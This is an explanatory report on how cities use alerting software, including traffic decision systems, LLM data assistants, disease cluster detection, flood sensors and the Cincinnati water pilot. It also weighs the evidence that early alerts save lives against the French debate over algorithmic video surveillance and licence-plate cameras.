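The charts an operator sees when drilling down into an alert usually come from a copy of the data, because querying the original systems at every click would slow them down. Software extracts recent readings, converts them and stores them for display. If the conversion goes wrong, the alert and the chart can both be wrong in the same way, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

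Some investigations end in a clear answer. In another of the guidance's examples, chlorine rises at one station while the stations upstream and downstream stay normal. The map shows that a crew repaired a main nearby and disinfected it with chlorine on the day the rise began. Residents have complained about the taste, so the utility flushes the hydrants and reviews its repair procedure. Philadelphia's water department has built a dashboard for this kind of investigation, according to EPA.

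### Prepared plans and forecasts

In some cities, software also proposes the response to traffic problems. The US government chose Dallas and San Diego to try this on busy highways, and their systems started work in April 2013 and February 2014, respectively. In Dallas, the agencies that run the highway, the city streets and public transport jointly approved more than 400 response plans in advance. The Federal Highway Administration's *Elements of Business Rules and Decision Support Systems within Integrated Corridor Management* gives example rules for choosing between them. All four rules below apply when traffic on the highway, US-75, has dropped below 30 miles per hour.

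| Lanes affected | Queue on US-75 | Speed on the alternative roads | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.5 to 1 mile | Frontage road above 20 mph | Short diversion to the frontage road |
| 1 or more | 1 mile or more | Frontage road above 20 mph | Long diversion to the frontage road |
| 2 or more | 1 mile or more | Frontage road below 20 mph, Greenville Avenue above 20 | Diversion to both roads |
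| 2 or more | 4 miles or more | Both below 20 mph | Diversion to both roads and to public transport |

These are also thresholds, but crossing one selects a plan. A coordinator then decides whether to use it. The Dallas design also included a model that forecast traffic 30 minutes ahead, because a diversion that makes sense now may send drivers into a jam that is still forming.

San Diego used forecasting more. Its software assembles plans from signal timings, message signs and ramp meters, the lights that control the rate at which cars enter a highway. More than a million combinations are possible, but rules agreed between the agencies leave far fewer to consider. The software can then simulate the corridor under each candidate plan, compare the result with doing nothing, and give operators a ranked list to approve or decline.

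FHWA's *Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Program* reports that operators seldom decline a recommended plan. When they do, it may be because a water main has broken on the diversion route or a school there is about to let out, and the software may have no data on either. A low refusal rate is hard to interpret because the plans may be good or operators may have stopped examining them. The forecast also misses some of the drivers whom navigation apps are sending around the same crash on other routes, so the software has to adjust for them as it happens.

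The US Department of Transportation's case study *Demonstrating Integrated Corridor Management in San Diego* (2021) found that the corridor management system was not in daily use and was activated only a few times during the evaluation. Managers found it a great help with major crashes, sporting events and bad weather. Prepared plans are probably most useful for such events, but because the events are rare, it takes a long time to learn whether the plans are the right ones.

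### Assistants that answer questions

With all these tools, the operator has to know which layer or chart to open. An assistant built on a large language model takes a question in ordinary words and searches for the data needed to answer it. *UrbanDS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs on the urban operations platform of Dongxihu, a district of Wuhan, China.

Most of the difficulty is in finding the right data. Before anyone asks a question, a language model that can write and run code, called an agent, opens each dataset and writes a guide to it. This guide, called a dataset skill, explains what the fields mean, what area and period the data cover and how to load them. Another agent records which datasets can be joined, for example when a column called "region_id" in one uses the same codes as "id" in another. Dongxihu has 103 dataset skills, covering subjects from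 emergency response to municipal pipe networks, with more than 2,200 links between them. When a user asks a question, a planning agent reads the short descriptions of the datasets, then the full guides to the most likely ones, and divides the task into steps. Other agents write and run the code for each step, and a final agent writes a report, which the user can ask to have revised.

Twelve people, most of them graduate researchers and urban professionals, tried UrbanDS for about a month. They estimated that a typical analysis took 4.08 hours by hand and 0.73 hours (about 44 minutes) with the platform, but nobody timed the two methods side by side. Eight of the twelve rated its helpfulness and ability to complete tasks at 4 or 5 out of 5, and the logs show that users checked and revised its output. Even if the estimates are right, 44 minutes is quick for a report but too slow for an operator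 responding to a new alert. UrbanDS also only answers users' questions and does not search the data for unexpected patterns, so it cannot replace anomaly detection.

The user study did not measure whether the answers were correct, so the researchers tested this separately with 450 questions they wrote about ten large Chinese cities. UrbanDS answered 70.0 per cent correctly, compared with 62.9 per cent for Claude Code, a general coding agent running on the same underlying model. Every system scored below 53 per cent on questions that needed four or more datasets, and three of the twelve users in Dongxihu usually worked with four to six. The test may be harder than the district's own work because the researchers disguised the file names, and a stronger model would probably do better. Without the guides, accuracy on questions involving both place and time dropped from 73.9 to 39.1 per cent,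 so a district that changes its data without updating the guides can expect more wrong answers.

An assistant handling the dirty-water alert in a control room could make several kinds of error. It might run the wrong query and count complaints from the neighbouring pressure zone. It might find an open order to flush a pipe and wrongly report that flushing had stirred up sediment, when the crew had not yet arrived. It might also write an accurate summary that omits the decisive reading. "Turbidity was normal on average" can be true of a day with two spikes, and if nobody took any samples, the assistant could accurately report "no abnormal samples". An operator looking at the charts would at least see the spikes and the missing samples. The UrbanDS test scores only final answers, so it doesn't measure how often each kind of error occurs.

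References to the source data help engineers catch some errors in an assistant's answers. In an announcement carried by ERTICO, the Canadian traffic technology company Miovision says that its assistant, Mateo, gives answers "with an audit trail citing original data sources". An engineer who follows the trail can discover that a query used the wrong junction. The trail is much less useful for finding a reading that the answer left out, because the answer has no reference to it.

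### How far the software may act

Control-room software differs in how much it does before a person decides. A simple scale has four levels.

| Level | What the software does | City example |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Shows a reading, an alert or an answer | Water-quality dashboards; video alerts at the Paris Olympics |
| Recommending | Proposes a response, which takes effect only if a person approves it | Diversion plans in Dallas |
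| Acting unless stopped | Carries out the response after a delay, unless a person cancels it | Fire detection in some large public buildings, where staff have a few minutes to investigate before the evacuation signal sounds |
| Acting alone | Carries out the response without waiting for anyone | Adaptive traffic signals |

The largest step is from recommending an action to taking it unless the operator cancels it, because the action then goes ahead even if the operator is busy or away from the desk, whereas a recommendation has no effect if nobody reads it.

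The level of automation can be a setting. According to Caltrans, California's transport department, the San Diego system can carry out its plans for signals and ramp meters automatically or after operators approve them. The regional planning body, SANDAG, lists the service as one that recommends courses of action. A city could therefore increase automation with the same software without buying anything new, and readers could not tell from a product description which setting is in use.

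Adaptive traffic signals are the most familiar case of software acting alone. Detectors in the road or on poles count the vehicles on each approach, and the software recalculates how long the lights should stay green. A textbook formula for the length of a full cycle, in seconds, is:

C = (1.5 × L + 5) / (1 − Y)

L is the time lost in each cycle while the lights change and traffic starts moving. Y measures how busy the junction is. The software calculates it by dividing the traffic arriving from each direction by the most that could pass if the light were always green, then adding the results.

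At an example crossroads, each direction can pass 1,800 vehicles an hour and L is 10 seconds. If 720 vehicles an hour arrive from north and south and 540 from east and west, Y is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and the cycle is about 67 seconds. The 57 seconds of usable green are divided in proportion to the traffic, with 32 going to north–south and 24 to east–west after rounding. If the end of a football match raises the east–west flow to 720, Y becomes 0.8, the cycle lengthens to 100 seconds, and each direction gets 45 seconds of green. Many adaptive systems move towards such timings a few seconds at a time, so that one unusual count doesn't disrupt traffic along the whole street.

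No operator could approve signal timing changes every minute or two at hundreds of junctions. Cities can let the software make them because each change is small and the next cycle can reverse it. The software also cannot override the minimum crossing time for pedestrians or the separate equipment at each junction that prevents conflicting directions from getting a green light together. The remaining errors are easy to overlook. A detector stuck on "occupied" will keep adding green time for an empty street, and no alert will appear unless the software also checks its detectors. The formula also reflects a policy choice to reduce delay to vehicles, so a full bus counts the same as a car with one person in it unless someone gives the bus more weight.

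Sending highway traffic through a neighbourhood is a bigger decision than extending a green light by ten seconds, and a mistake takes longer to undo. In a 2019 document, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) described a system that puts plans into effect on its own as the ultimate goal, but advised agencies to rely mainly on people for the time being. It also noted that agencies can benefit without heavy automation.

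### Which city agents are running

Much of what cities and vendors now announce concerns AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps. The clearest case of agents acting alone is on an internal IT help desk rather than in a control room. Andrews (2026), in *Raleigh moves AI agents into city services*, reports that the help desk agents in Raleigh, North Carolina, resolve nearly half of staff requests without human intervention. The city's target is 85 per cent. In August 2026 it was still planning to extend the agents to services for residents.

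Officials in Chicago use Mateo to check public transport data, and Detroit uses it to help find faults such as dirty camera lenses, according to Rueter in *Miovison Launches AI Agent for Traffic Data and Management*. This account comes from Miovision's head of marketing, not from either city. Miovision says that Mateo has read-only access, which puts it at the level of informing. In a May 2026 press release, the company announced a product that would take Mateo closer to action by combining it with new tools for revising signal timings and sending them to junctions remotely (Miovision, 2026). The press release is not evidence that any city is using the product.

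*Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension* (Quinlan, 2026) describes other cities' experiments with chatbots that use city maps to answer residents' questions about places. These chatbots don't handle alerts.

The more ambitious accounts mostly describe future uses. In *Next Level Responsiveness*, Goldsmith and Swope (2026) imagine a traffic engineer who asks how many drivers ran a red light at a particular junction and immediately adjusts the signals. They also expect AI agents to search across several departments' databases, for example to trace a street's rat problem to restaurants, rubbish collection or poor lighting. They name no city where either happens. *The Agentic City*, published by Data-Smart City Solutions in the same Harvard programme, describes its model of staff and agents working together as a vision.

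*UrbanInsight* (Gupta, Haque and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model much earlier in the process, to write the rules that decide which sensor readings go to the central system. In a simulation, this cut the data sent by 88 per cent. But if a rule discarded an important reading, an operator who drilled down into the data would not find it. It is unclear how often this would happen, because the paper reports a recall of 0.534 and a true-positive rate of 0.940. Both terms mean the share of real anomalies that the software catches, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

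## The case that early alerts save time and lives

Supporters of these tools usually begin by arguing that city staff have more data than they can review. New York City's health department receives about 1,000 reports of communicable disease a day, according to Greene, Peterson and colleagues (2016) in *Daily Reportable Disease Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection, New York City, New York, USA*. The reports cover more than 70 diseases among 8.5 million people, and someone reading them one at a time could easily miss that eight patients live near one another. Video takes even longer to review. Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis, and Swope argue that software spares staff thousands of hours of viewing and lets a city deal with problems before anyone calls 311 or 911. Ramaswami (2026), who has a stake in the matter as the head of a Google project that organises public data, complains in *Solving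 Big Problems With Big Data* that scattered data keep cities "blind to their own complexity".

Delay matters because many hazards go on hurting people until the city stops them. Levin-Rector and colleagues write that detecting a serious outbreak even a day or two earlier can potentially save lives. For a source that infects people at a steady rate, the gain is roughly:

deaths avoided = days gained × new infections per day × share of patients who die

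"Days gained" here means how many days sooner the city shuts off the source, so an alert that sits in an inbox over the weekend saves no time.

Supporters add that people still make the decisions. In New York, the software sends each cluster of cases to the department's specialists in that disease, who decide whether to investigate. But the order in which software presents problems affects which ones staff have time for.

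Supporters also make a moral argument, usually by implication. Suppose a city already holds records that would reveal an outbreak and could search them cheaply. If it doesn't and people die, it can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know, because it chose not to find out. The independent panel on Calgary's burst water main came close to this reasoning when it traced the rupture to inspections that the city had put off despite knowing of the risk.

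The argument that a city is answerable for not looking holds only if the city has reason to expect harm, could do something about it, and would impose a burden that residents would accept, including any loss of privacy. Without those conditions, it would oblige a city to monitor everything. The argument also applies to cities that buy the software and then neglect it, since a city answerable for not looking is surely answerable for ignoring an alert it received.

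### New York's outbreak alerts

The health department began running the space–time scan statistic every day in February 2014. The analysis covered 35 diseases, with a second analysis of young children for three of them. The software emailed staff about any cluster that would occur by chance less than once in 100 days.

On Friday 17 July 2015, New York City's automated disease surveillance system flagged a cluster of eight legionellosis cases over eight days, centred on the South Bronx. People catch legionellosis by breathing in droplets of contaminated water, and its severe form, Legionnaires' disease, is a pneumonia. A cluster like this would occur by chance about once in 500 days. On Monday 20 July, staff investigating individual cases independently noticed the increase. The next day, a nurse responsible for infection control in the area telephoned to report it.

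City, state and federal investigators traced a 2015 outbreak of Legionnaires’ disease in the Bronx to a cooling tower, part of a building's air-conditioning system. *Legionnaires’ Disease Outbreak Caused by Endemic Strain of Legionella pneumophila, New York* reports 138 cases and 16 deaths. The outbreak was one of three in the Bronx within three months that year, according to *Rolling epidemic of Legionnaires’ disease outbreaks in small geographic areas*.

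The alert came three days before staff noticed the outbreak and four days before the nurse called. This is unusually good evidence, because the department recorded when people found the same outbreak by other means. But two of the three days were a weekend, and Greene and colleagues don't say whether anyone acted on the alert before Monday. The days gained, as the formula defines them, could therefore be anywhere from zero to about three. At this outbreak's death rate, preventing nine cases would have saved roughly one life, so even one day might have mattered a good deal, though nobody has shown that it did.

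The department's other main example is an outbreak of shigellosis, a contagious bowel infection, in Brooklyn's observant Jewish community. It began in late October 2014, and the software flagged it on 14 November, when there were nine cases. Staff did not routinely investigate single reports of shigellosis, so they could not spot the pattern through individual investigations the way they had in the Bronx. The department credits the software alone with the early detection. Staff then visited schools, daycare centres and health fairs to promote handwashing, and the outbreak subsided by mid-March. It is much harder to say whether the visits shortened the outbreak, since shigellosis outbreaks in this community come and go in cycles.

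Over a year the system produced 28 separate alerts, which staff considered a reasonable number to investigate. A third of them were for legionellosis. If the 38 daily analyses were independent tests, chance alone would produce about 139 alerts a year at the threshold used. The actual count was probably lower because a cluster that lasts for days counts only once, and because many of the diseases are too rare to form clusters. A threshold of once in 30 days would have produced 70 alerts.

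Not all of the alerts were useful. One was for six people in the Bronx with giardiasis, an intestinal infection. Such a cluster would occur by chance only once in 1,000 days, which made it statistically stronger than the Legionnaires' alert. But the six belonged to one household and had been infected while travelling abroad, so there was nothing for the city to do. Greene and colleagues name four clusters that prompted an investigation and two that led to no public health response. They don't report how many of the others were useful, so the overall share is unknown.

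New Jersey's health department had a similar experience with the same software. Gleason and Ross (2022) report in *Development and Evaluation of Statewide Prospective Spatiotemporal Legionellosis Cluster Surveillance, New Jersey* that the software detected three community clusters of Legionnaires' disease, which the department investigated. For the smaller clusters, standard case data showed no common source.

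Even a prompt disease alert comes after people have fallen ill. In July 2025 New York's health department detected another cluster of Legionnaires' disease, in Central Harlem, which grew to 118 cases and 7 deaths. Investigators matched the bacteria to two cooling towers, one at a hospital run by the city's public hospital system, according to *Lessons learned on access, equity, and collaboration between public hospital Infectious Diseases*. Early detection can limit such an outbreak, but preventing one requires maintaining the towers.

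### Street sensors for floods

FloodNet is a network of sensors that measure the depth of water on New York's streets and pavements. Universities run it with city agencies, and the city has paid more than $6 million to install the sensors. The network had 400 sensors by the summer of 2026 and had recorded more than 2,400 floods since October 2020, according to NYU Tandon's *FloodNet NYC Reaches 400 Sensors, Providing Citywide View of Street-Level Flooding*.

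City agencies previously relied on 911 calls and social media to find out which streets were flooded during a storm. The only systematic record was residents' reports to 311, which depend on who complains. Lamp-post sensors don't have that bias, but the city still has to choose where to install them, which it did with help from community organisations.

The city's emergency management agency receives the readings live and uses them to direct recovery work in the hours after a storm. The National Weather Service's New York office uses them to help decide on flood warnings. During a storm on 20 May 2026, sensors recorded nearly four feet of water in Hollis, Queens, while people in other parts of the city hardly noticed the rain. Knowing where the flooding is could help a dispatcher decide where to send a limited number of crews.

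Rohit Aggarwala, then New York City's chief climate officer, called FloodNet's sensors "life-saving, innovative technology" in NYU Tandon's *FloodNet tracking system set for large expansion across all five boroughs*. The sensors may save lives, but the published case for them rests on how many floods they recorded and who receives the data, and includes no measure of how much sooner help arrived.

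The sensors also miss some of the most dangerous flooding. In the Howard Beach–Lindenwood neighbourhood, they recorded 77 floods in about two years, the deepest 31 inches. But the data cover only the spots that have sensors and leave out flooding inside buildings, according to New York City's *Local flood report for Howard Beach-Lindenwood* (2023). Water that never passes under a sensor could seriously endanger someone asleep in a basement flat.

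Testing whether the sensors give earlier warning would be fairly easy, because the city publishes both the flood readings and the 311 complaints. For each flood, a researcher could compare the time the water reached, say, six inches with the time of the first complaint nearby. Emergency call and dispatch records would then show whether crews set out any sooner.

### The Cincinnati water pilot

Cincinnati's water utility kept a much fuller count of its alerts. From January 2008 to June 2010, it and EPA tested a contamination warning system. Fifteen stations around the pipe network measured chlorine, acidity, organic carbon and other properties of the water, and software looked for unusual patterns. The equipment is old now, but few cities have published such a complete account of what caused their alerts. The table gives the causes of all 1,977 live water-quality alerts, from EPA's *Water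 Security Initiative* (2014).

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faults or wrong settings in the detection software | 641 | 32.4% |
| Ordinary variation in the water | 620 | 31.4% |
| Faulty equipment at a station | 358 | 18.1% |
| Communication failures | 261 | 13.2% |
| Staff errors during maintenance | 36 | 1.8% |
| A real anomaly in the water | 61 | 3.1% |

Problems with the monitoring system's own software, sensors, data links or maintenance caused about two-thirds of the alerts. The utility could fix many of these problems, and monthly alerts fell from 154 at the start to 19 at the end.

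EPA then ran the stored data through a corrected version of the software. False alerts dropped from 1,916 to 770, but correct ones also dropped, from 61 to 39. The comparison isn't exact, because the live software was down for some periods that the second run covered. Still, it shows how hard it is to remove false alerts without losing correct ones.

No contamination occurred, so none of the 61 correct alerts involved it. Reviewers found 49 real anomalies in the data, and the software had detected 34 of them, including both burst mains. Most of the 49 resulted from the utility's own work, such as unusual pumping, changes at a treatment plant or pipe repairs. Staff said that investigating the alerts taught them more about their network, a modest benefit for a system meant to detect contamination.

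The alerts were not always early. EPA could time only the four anomalies that began at a treatment plant, and the median delay before the first alert was 13.1 hours, mostly because the water took hours to reach a station. One night in February 2010, chlorine in the water leaving the main plant more than doubled. A station downstream raised an alert 7.7 hours later, and the investigator quickly found the explanation in the plant's own readings, which the utility had held all along.

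The evidence that the system would save lives comes from simulation. A companion volume of EPA's *Water Security Initiative* (2014) covers the whole pilot, which also monitored customer complaints, health data and break-ins at water facilities. EPA modelled 2,015 contamination incidents, and the combined system detected 98 per cent of them. It reduced simulated deaths by 99 per cent in one example with a biological agent and by 55 per cent in another with a fast-acting toxic chemical. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly staff respond and whether residents obey a warning not to use the water.

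Customer complaints detected 564 of the simulated attacks on the pipe network and were the first signal in 547 of them. People notice water that tastes or smells wrong, and the software only had to count their calls. Complaints don't help detect a contaminant without taste or smell. When such a contaminant also took days to cause symptoms, the water sensors nearly always detected the attack before the health data, if both detected it. But the sensors detected only about a third of the attacks with these slow-acting contaminants, because the contaminated water often never reached a station at a high enough concentration.

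EPA estimated that the whole system cost $19 million over 20 years and found that the benefits would exceed this in 23 of 30 modelled incidents, if the incident happened. In one toxic chemical incident, the system's benefits were $72 million, so preparing for that incident alone would be worth the cost only if its chance of happening in those 20 years were above about one in four. For another, with benefits of $2.6 billion, a chance of one in 137 would be enough. EPA acknowledged that contamination is very unlikely and that the business case depends largely on everyday benefits. For the water-quality stations, the only everyday benefit it could put a dollar value on was a small saving on chlorine.

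### What a fair comparison would need

Critics say that accounts like these are success stories without controls, and they are right about lives saved. Greene and colleagues had no comparison group, NYU Tandon gives no figure for time saved, and the Cincinnati deaths were avoided only in a model. People who run a system also have an interest in describing the outbreak it caught first and leaving out the one it missed.

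The objection is weaker against the claim that alerts come earlier, because a city can test that claim without comparing itself to a city that lacks the software. It needs a complete list of alerts and missed events, with the times when the software raised each alert, a person read it, the city acted, and someone found the same problem by another route. New York has this information for the Bronx outbreak, except for what happened over the weekend, but a single case can't show how often the software detects a problem first.

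A health department can add cases by replaying past outbreaks. Levin-Rector and colleagues recommend feeding the software only the data available on each day of a known outbreak and seeing when it would have raised an alert. This is cheap and safe, but it is biased because it can't test the software on outbreaks that everybody missed. It also leaves out the staff, who might have dismissed the alert. A fair test would compare the software with the city's existing practice, which in New York included a weekly statistical check of 42 neighbourhoods and calls from observant nurses.

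To learn whether alerts change outcomes, a city would have to give them to some operators or districts and not others, at least for a while. Researchers in Copenhagen did this with emergency calls, so a randomised trial is possible. A city that can't afford to equip every district at once could choose at random which ones go first. With flood sensors, for instance, it could then compare how long crews took to close flooded roads in those districts and in the ones still waiting.

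Deaths are a poor measure for most trials of early alerts because the events are too rare. New York's two largest Legionnaires' outbreaks of the past dozen years came a decade apart, and no health department would withhold an alert about a lethal disease to create a control group. Supporters can reasonably argue that a cheap system is a sensible precaution even without such proof, but that is a much weaker claim than saying it saves lives.

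### Why these uses raise fewer objections

Flood and water sensors attract less opposition than cameras, mainly because they collect data about places. NYC Open Data's *FloodNet* describes water depth measurements taken every minute. Nobody could use these measurements, or the chlorine level in a pipe, to find out who was on the street.

Disease data are sensitive even when they are described as aggregated. The software groups cases by census tract, which in New York has about 3,800 residents on average, but it starts from individual patients' records and home addresses, and staff get a list of the patients in each cluster. The safeguards are that the analysis runs on the department's own computers and that its purpose is to stop an infection. Doctors and laboratories were already sending in these reports, so the city did not have to collect anything new about people. The scan can still draw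 attention to an identifiable group, as it did in Brooklyn, where it led to advice about handwashing.

False alerts also have minor consequences in most of these cases. In Cincinnati, operators took a median of 4.5 minutes to check a water-quality alert. At that rate, checking all 1,916 false alerts would have taken about 144 hours over two and a half years. *Identifying water contamination* (Haas, 2011) describes a health alert that officials attributed to a heat wave after a 15-minute conference call. A false gunshot alert, however, can send armed police to a street where nothing has happened.

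A false alert does little harm only while the city responds in steps, from checking the data to visiting the site, taking a sample and testing it in a laboratory. Those steps take time, and in a real emergency the city may have to act before finishing them. In EPA's example with the biological agent, the utility warns the public more than an hour before it has confirmed the contamination, and most of the lives saved depend on that warning. If the alert were false, the city would have told hundreds of thousands of people to stop using their water for no reason.

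## The case that monitoring of public space spreads beyond its purpose

A street camera, unlike a flood sensor, records everyone who passes, and software can search the same images for fires one year and for people sitting on the pavement the next. For this reason, civil-liberties groups argue that a city that buys such software for one purpose will find others, and that constant analysis changes life in the street even when every alert is correct.

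France offers the best test of the claim that monitoring spreads beyond its purpose. Its law on the Paris Olympics allowed algorithmic video surveillance only until a fixed date, so the government has had to ask parliament for each extension in public. Three critics appear throughout the French debate: La Quadrature du Net, an association that campaigns for digital rights; the Commission nationale consultative des droits de l'homme (CNCDH), which advises the government on human rights; and the Defender of Rights, an independent state authority that protects people in their dealings with public services.

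### What constant analysis changes

CNCDH's *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), adopted unanimously five weeks before the Olympics, cites an estimate of 90,000 public-security cameras in France. Control-room staff cannot watch them all, and passers-by are protected because nobody looks at most of the footage. Software that examines every image removes that protection, even if no cameras are added. CNCDH concludes that the software continues a policy dating from 1995, when France legalised cameras in public places, but seems to change the nature of the camera.

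How much difference the software makes depends on what it looks for. CNCDH agrees with the French data regulator, CNIL, that it makes no sense to judge all such systems alike. Software that detects the start of a fire needs no information about the people nearby, whereas software that tracks one person from camera to camera is equivalent to having the police follow that person. The commission also objects that suppliers usually choose the images used to train the software, so a private company helps decide what the police will treat as suspicious.

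### Who decides what is abnormal

Supporters often say that the software detects abnormal behaviour. When the French interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, said so in the lower house of parliament on 10 July 2026, a deputy called out to ask what "abnormal" meant, according to the official record (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu intégral*, 2026). In the French trial, it means the eight events listed in the government's decree.

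CNCDH accepts several of the eight events in the decree. It objects to the alert for people who move against the usual direction, which it thinks reflects an excessively standardised idea of public order and could lead to unjustified police stops. People may turn back because they have forgotten a bag or lost sight of a child. The commission also asks who decides when a crowd is too dense, since the decree lists crowd density as an event but lets the software's users set the threshold.

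Software can learn criteria from its training images that nobody specified. In one of CNCDH's examples, a supplier trains software on past footage of worrying situations, and the software learns to associate hoods with risk because they recur in the footage. The commission says that checking a model for such bias is wishful thinking at present, because it is almost impossible to identify what the model has learned, but it thinks a user can find discrimination in the results. Operators can also add bias, for instance by telling the software to look for a type of vehicle driven mostly by one part of the population.

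Homeless people have the most reason to worry about these errors. In July 2026 the deputy Roger Vicot argued against a broad extension partly because the Olympic software had mistaken homeless people for abandoned objects. Another deputy, Élisa Martin, told the house that the behaviour of political activists and the poorest people is most easily classed as suspicious, and said the Defender of Rights had shown this.

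Software that made mistakes at the same rate for everyone would still affect homeless people far more, because they are often in view for much longer. At an equal error rate, someone who spends twelve hours in a square can expect 144 times as many false alerts as someone who crosses it in five minutes. Better training images would reduce false alerts for both people but would not change the ratio. A supplier could therefore say truthfully that its software treats everyone alike while a handful of people account for most of its mistakes.

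None of the critics counts alerts by group, so the claim that homeless people are flagged most remains an inference, though a good one. The 2023 law required operators to record alerts and what they did about them, so an evaluator could check the claim by counting alerts in a sample of those records.

### The chilling effect

People who think they are being watched may avoid things they are entitled to do, such as joining a demonstration. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Martin argued that the software leads people to censor themselves because they start to wonder whether some harmless act might get them into trouble. CNCDH regards public space as a place where people have historically been able to move about anonymously, and it counts the freedom to demonstrate anonymously among the things at risk.

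Unlike the usual account of how this happens, the commission's doesn't require the software to identify anybody. Notices about cameras are rare and small. Residents learn from the news that the cameras have become more capable, and they hear about facial recognition in authoritarian countries. Unless they search the official texts, they are unlikely to discover exactly what the local software detects, so they may feel more closely watched than they are. If that is right, a ban on facial recognition prevents the harm only among people who know about the ban and believe it. Clearer notices might help, although a sign listing the behaviour that triggers an alert could unsettle as many people as it reassured.

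Neither CNCDH nor the deputies provide a measurement of the effect. It is hard to measure because people who stay away from a demonstration do not appear in the footage. Surveys before and after installation, with a comparison district, would be a start.

### How a system finds new uses

La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) describes a "strategy of small steps", in which each extension makes the software a little more ordinary and prevents a real debate about whether to have it. The software can spread this way even without a plan. Once a city has paid for cameras, cables and a staffed room, searching the same images for one more event costs little, and any department with a problem in the street has a reason to ask for it.

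In France, parliament has gradually lengthened the 1995 list of purposes that justify an ordinary street camera, and the list now has eleven entries. A 2021 law let local government employees outside the municipal police watch the images. When parliament legalised police drones in 2022, it allowed their use for securing public gatherings and monitoring borders, neither of which was on the list for fixed cameras. Rio's control centre was designed around floods but later took in a large police-support unit.

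Some French public bodies used video-analysis software before any law clearly allowed it. RATP, the Paris transport operator, tried mask-detection software at Châtelet station in 2020, before the government authorised RATP and the national railway to measure mask-wearing with cameras. The town of Moirans, near Grenoble, was using analysis software on its street cameras when an administrative court ruled the practice unlawful in January 2025. CNCDH cites press reports that several municipal police forces used facial recognition without any legal basis. The news outlet Disclose reported the same of the national police in November 2023. The interior minister announced an inquiry due to finish within three months, but by June 2024 the government had released nothing about it.

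In a current example, La Quadrature du Net reports that shops still widely use software meant to detect movements associated with shoplifting, although both CNIL and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, have found it unlawful. The association sees the bill to legalise the software as an attempt to rescue the companies that sell it.

These cases are the critics' best evidence, because no parliament had approved the use. They also complicate the argument against legalisation. If towns and shops install the software anyway, a law with limits might restrain them more than no law does. That depends on whether anyone enforces the limits, and the shops' use of the software suggests that enforcement was weak even when such use was not allowed at all.

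### The end date that moved

The French trial has had three end dates and a gap.

| Date | What happened | Effect on the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2023 | Law on the Paris Olympics | Allowed until 31 March 2025 |
| 24 April 2025 | The Constitutional Council rejected an extension in a transport security law | No legal basis after 31 March |
| Later | Parliament renewed the trial, with the 2030 Winter Olympics as the reason | Allowed until 2027 |
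| 10 July 2026 | The lower house debated a government amendment that restored a further extension, which it adopted | 2030 proposed |
| 21 July 2026 | Parliament adopted the final text | Allowed until 31 December 2030, in more places |
| 14 August 2026 | The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law | The extension stands |

The Council objected in 2025 on procedural grounds. In France an amendment must have at least an indirect link to the bill it joins. Levain (2025), in *Contribution extérieure sur la loi*, a submission on a different law for La Quadrature du Net, notes that the Council found no such link here, even though the trial would have applied to transport among other places. The decision therefore did not support the critics on privacy, and parliament could still pass the same extension in a more suitable bill.

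The extension to 2027 would have run out before the event that was supposed to justify it, the Winter Olympics in February 2030. Supporters argued that preparation takes time. In a committee hearing at the Assemblée nationale, one of them said that the deadlines before the Paris Olympics had been too short to choose and adjust the software properly, and that the same thing would happen again without an early start. But starting early for 2030 implied from the beginning that another extension would be needed.

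The July 2026 law, known as RIPOST, changes the date and also widens the scope of the 2023 law, which covered sports, leisure and cultural events. The government's proposal, Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N° 907* (2026), added other events, such as an international summit, and places such as tourist sites. Under the final text, published by the Sénat, the upper house, the interior minister draws up the list of buildings and public places. Nuñez told deputies that the Louvre and its surroundings would be one of the main ones. The rapporteur, the deputy who steers a bill through the house, also mentioned Notre-Dame, Mont-Saint-Michel and the largest railway stations.

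Authorisations for events last one month and can be renewed. La Quadrature du Net describes the new limit for buildings and public places as three months, renewable, but this applies only where the risk comes from exceptional circumstances. Where the minister considers the risk permanent, the software may run for as long as the camera permit, which in France is normally five years, so in practice it could run until the trial ends. The authorities must suspend an authorisation as soon as its conditions are no longer met, but this does little to limit use at a site whose risk is considered permanent.

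Parliament did refuse to allow the software in one new setting, shops. The Assemblée nationale had passed a separate bill that would have let shops use it to detect a risk of theft. When that bill stalled, the deputy Paul Midy put its content into an amendment to RIPOST, but the joint committee of the two houses removed it. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Council struck down several parts of the law but upheld most of it. The extension remains in the law as Article 50.

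Use of the software has clearly spread in time and place. Its legal purpose, preventing terrorism and serious attacks on people's safety, is the same as in 2023, as the government stressed in its amendment. A proposal to cover theft from shops would have gone beyond that purpose, and it did not pass. But the purpose is broad enough to allow many uses. La Quadrature du Net points out that prefects, the state's local representatives, had already found the required level of risk at Taylor Swift concerts, a music awards ceremony and Paris Saint-Germain football matches. Crowds of that size may really be at risk, in which case the critics are objecting more to the law's wording than to any breach of it.

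### Licence-plate cameras

Licence-plate readers can be put to new uses without any change to the camera. *Flock, l'entreprise de surveillance au cœur des controverses aux Etats-Unis* (Chatellier, 2026), an account from CNIL's research lab, traces the largest American network to a series of car break-ins in Atlanta. Police told an engineer, Garrett Langley, that they could do nothing without the thieves' plate numbers. In 2017 he and two former classmates founded Flock Safety, whose first camera was a solar-powered phone on a lamp post. They sold the system to residents' associations and then, from 2020, to police forces, which put the cameras on public roads.

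Flock now has 120,000 cameras, in every state except Alaska, and contracts with 7,000 police forces, about 40 per cent of the country's total. Besides the licence plate, the cameras record a car's colour, make and model, its dents and bumper stickers, and objects visible inside. Police can search for a vehicle in the data, which the company keeps for 30 days, and can ask for an alert when it next passes a camera.

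A search covers the whole national network. A town council that approves cameras to catch local burglars therefore makes its residents' journeys available to police forces it has never dealt with, whose laws and priorities may differ from its own. In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched Flock cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Even if that was the reason, the towns whose cameras the office searched probably did not install them with such a case in mind.

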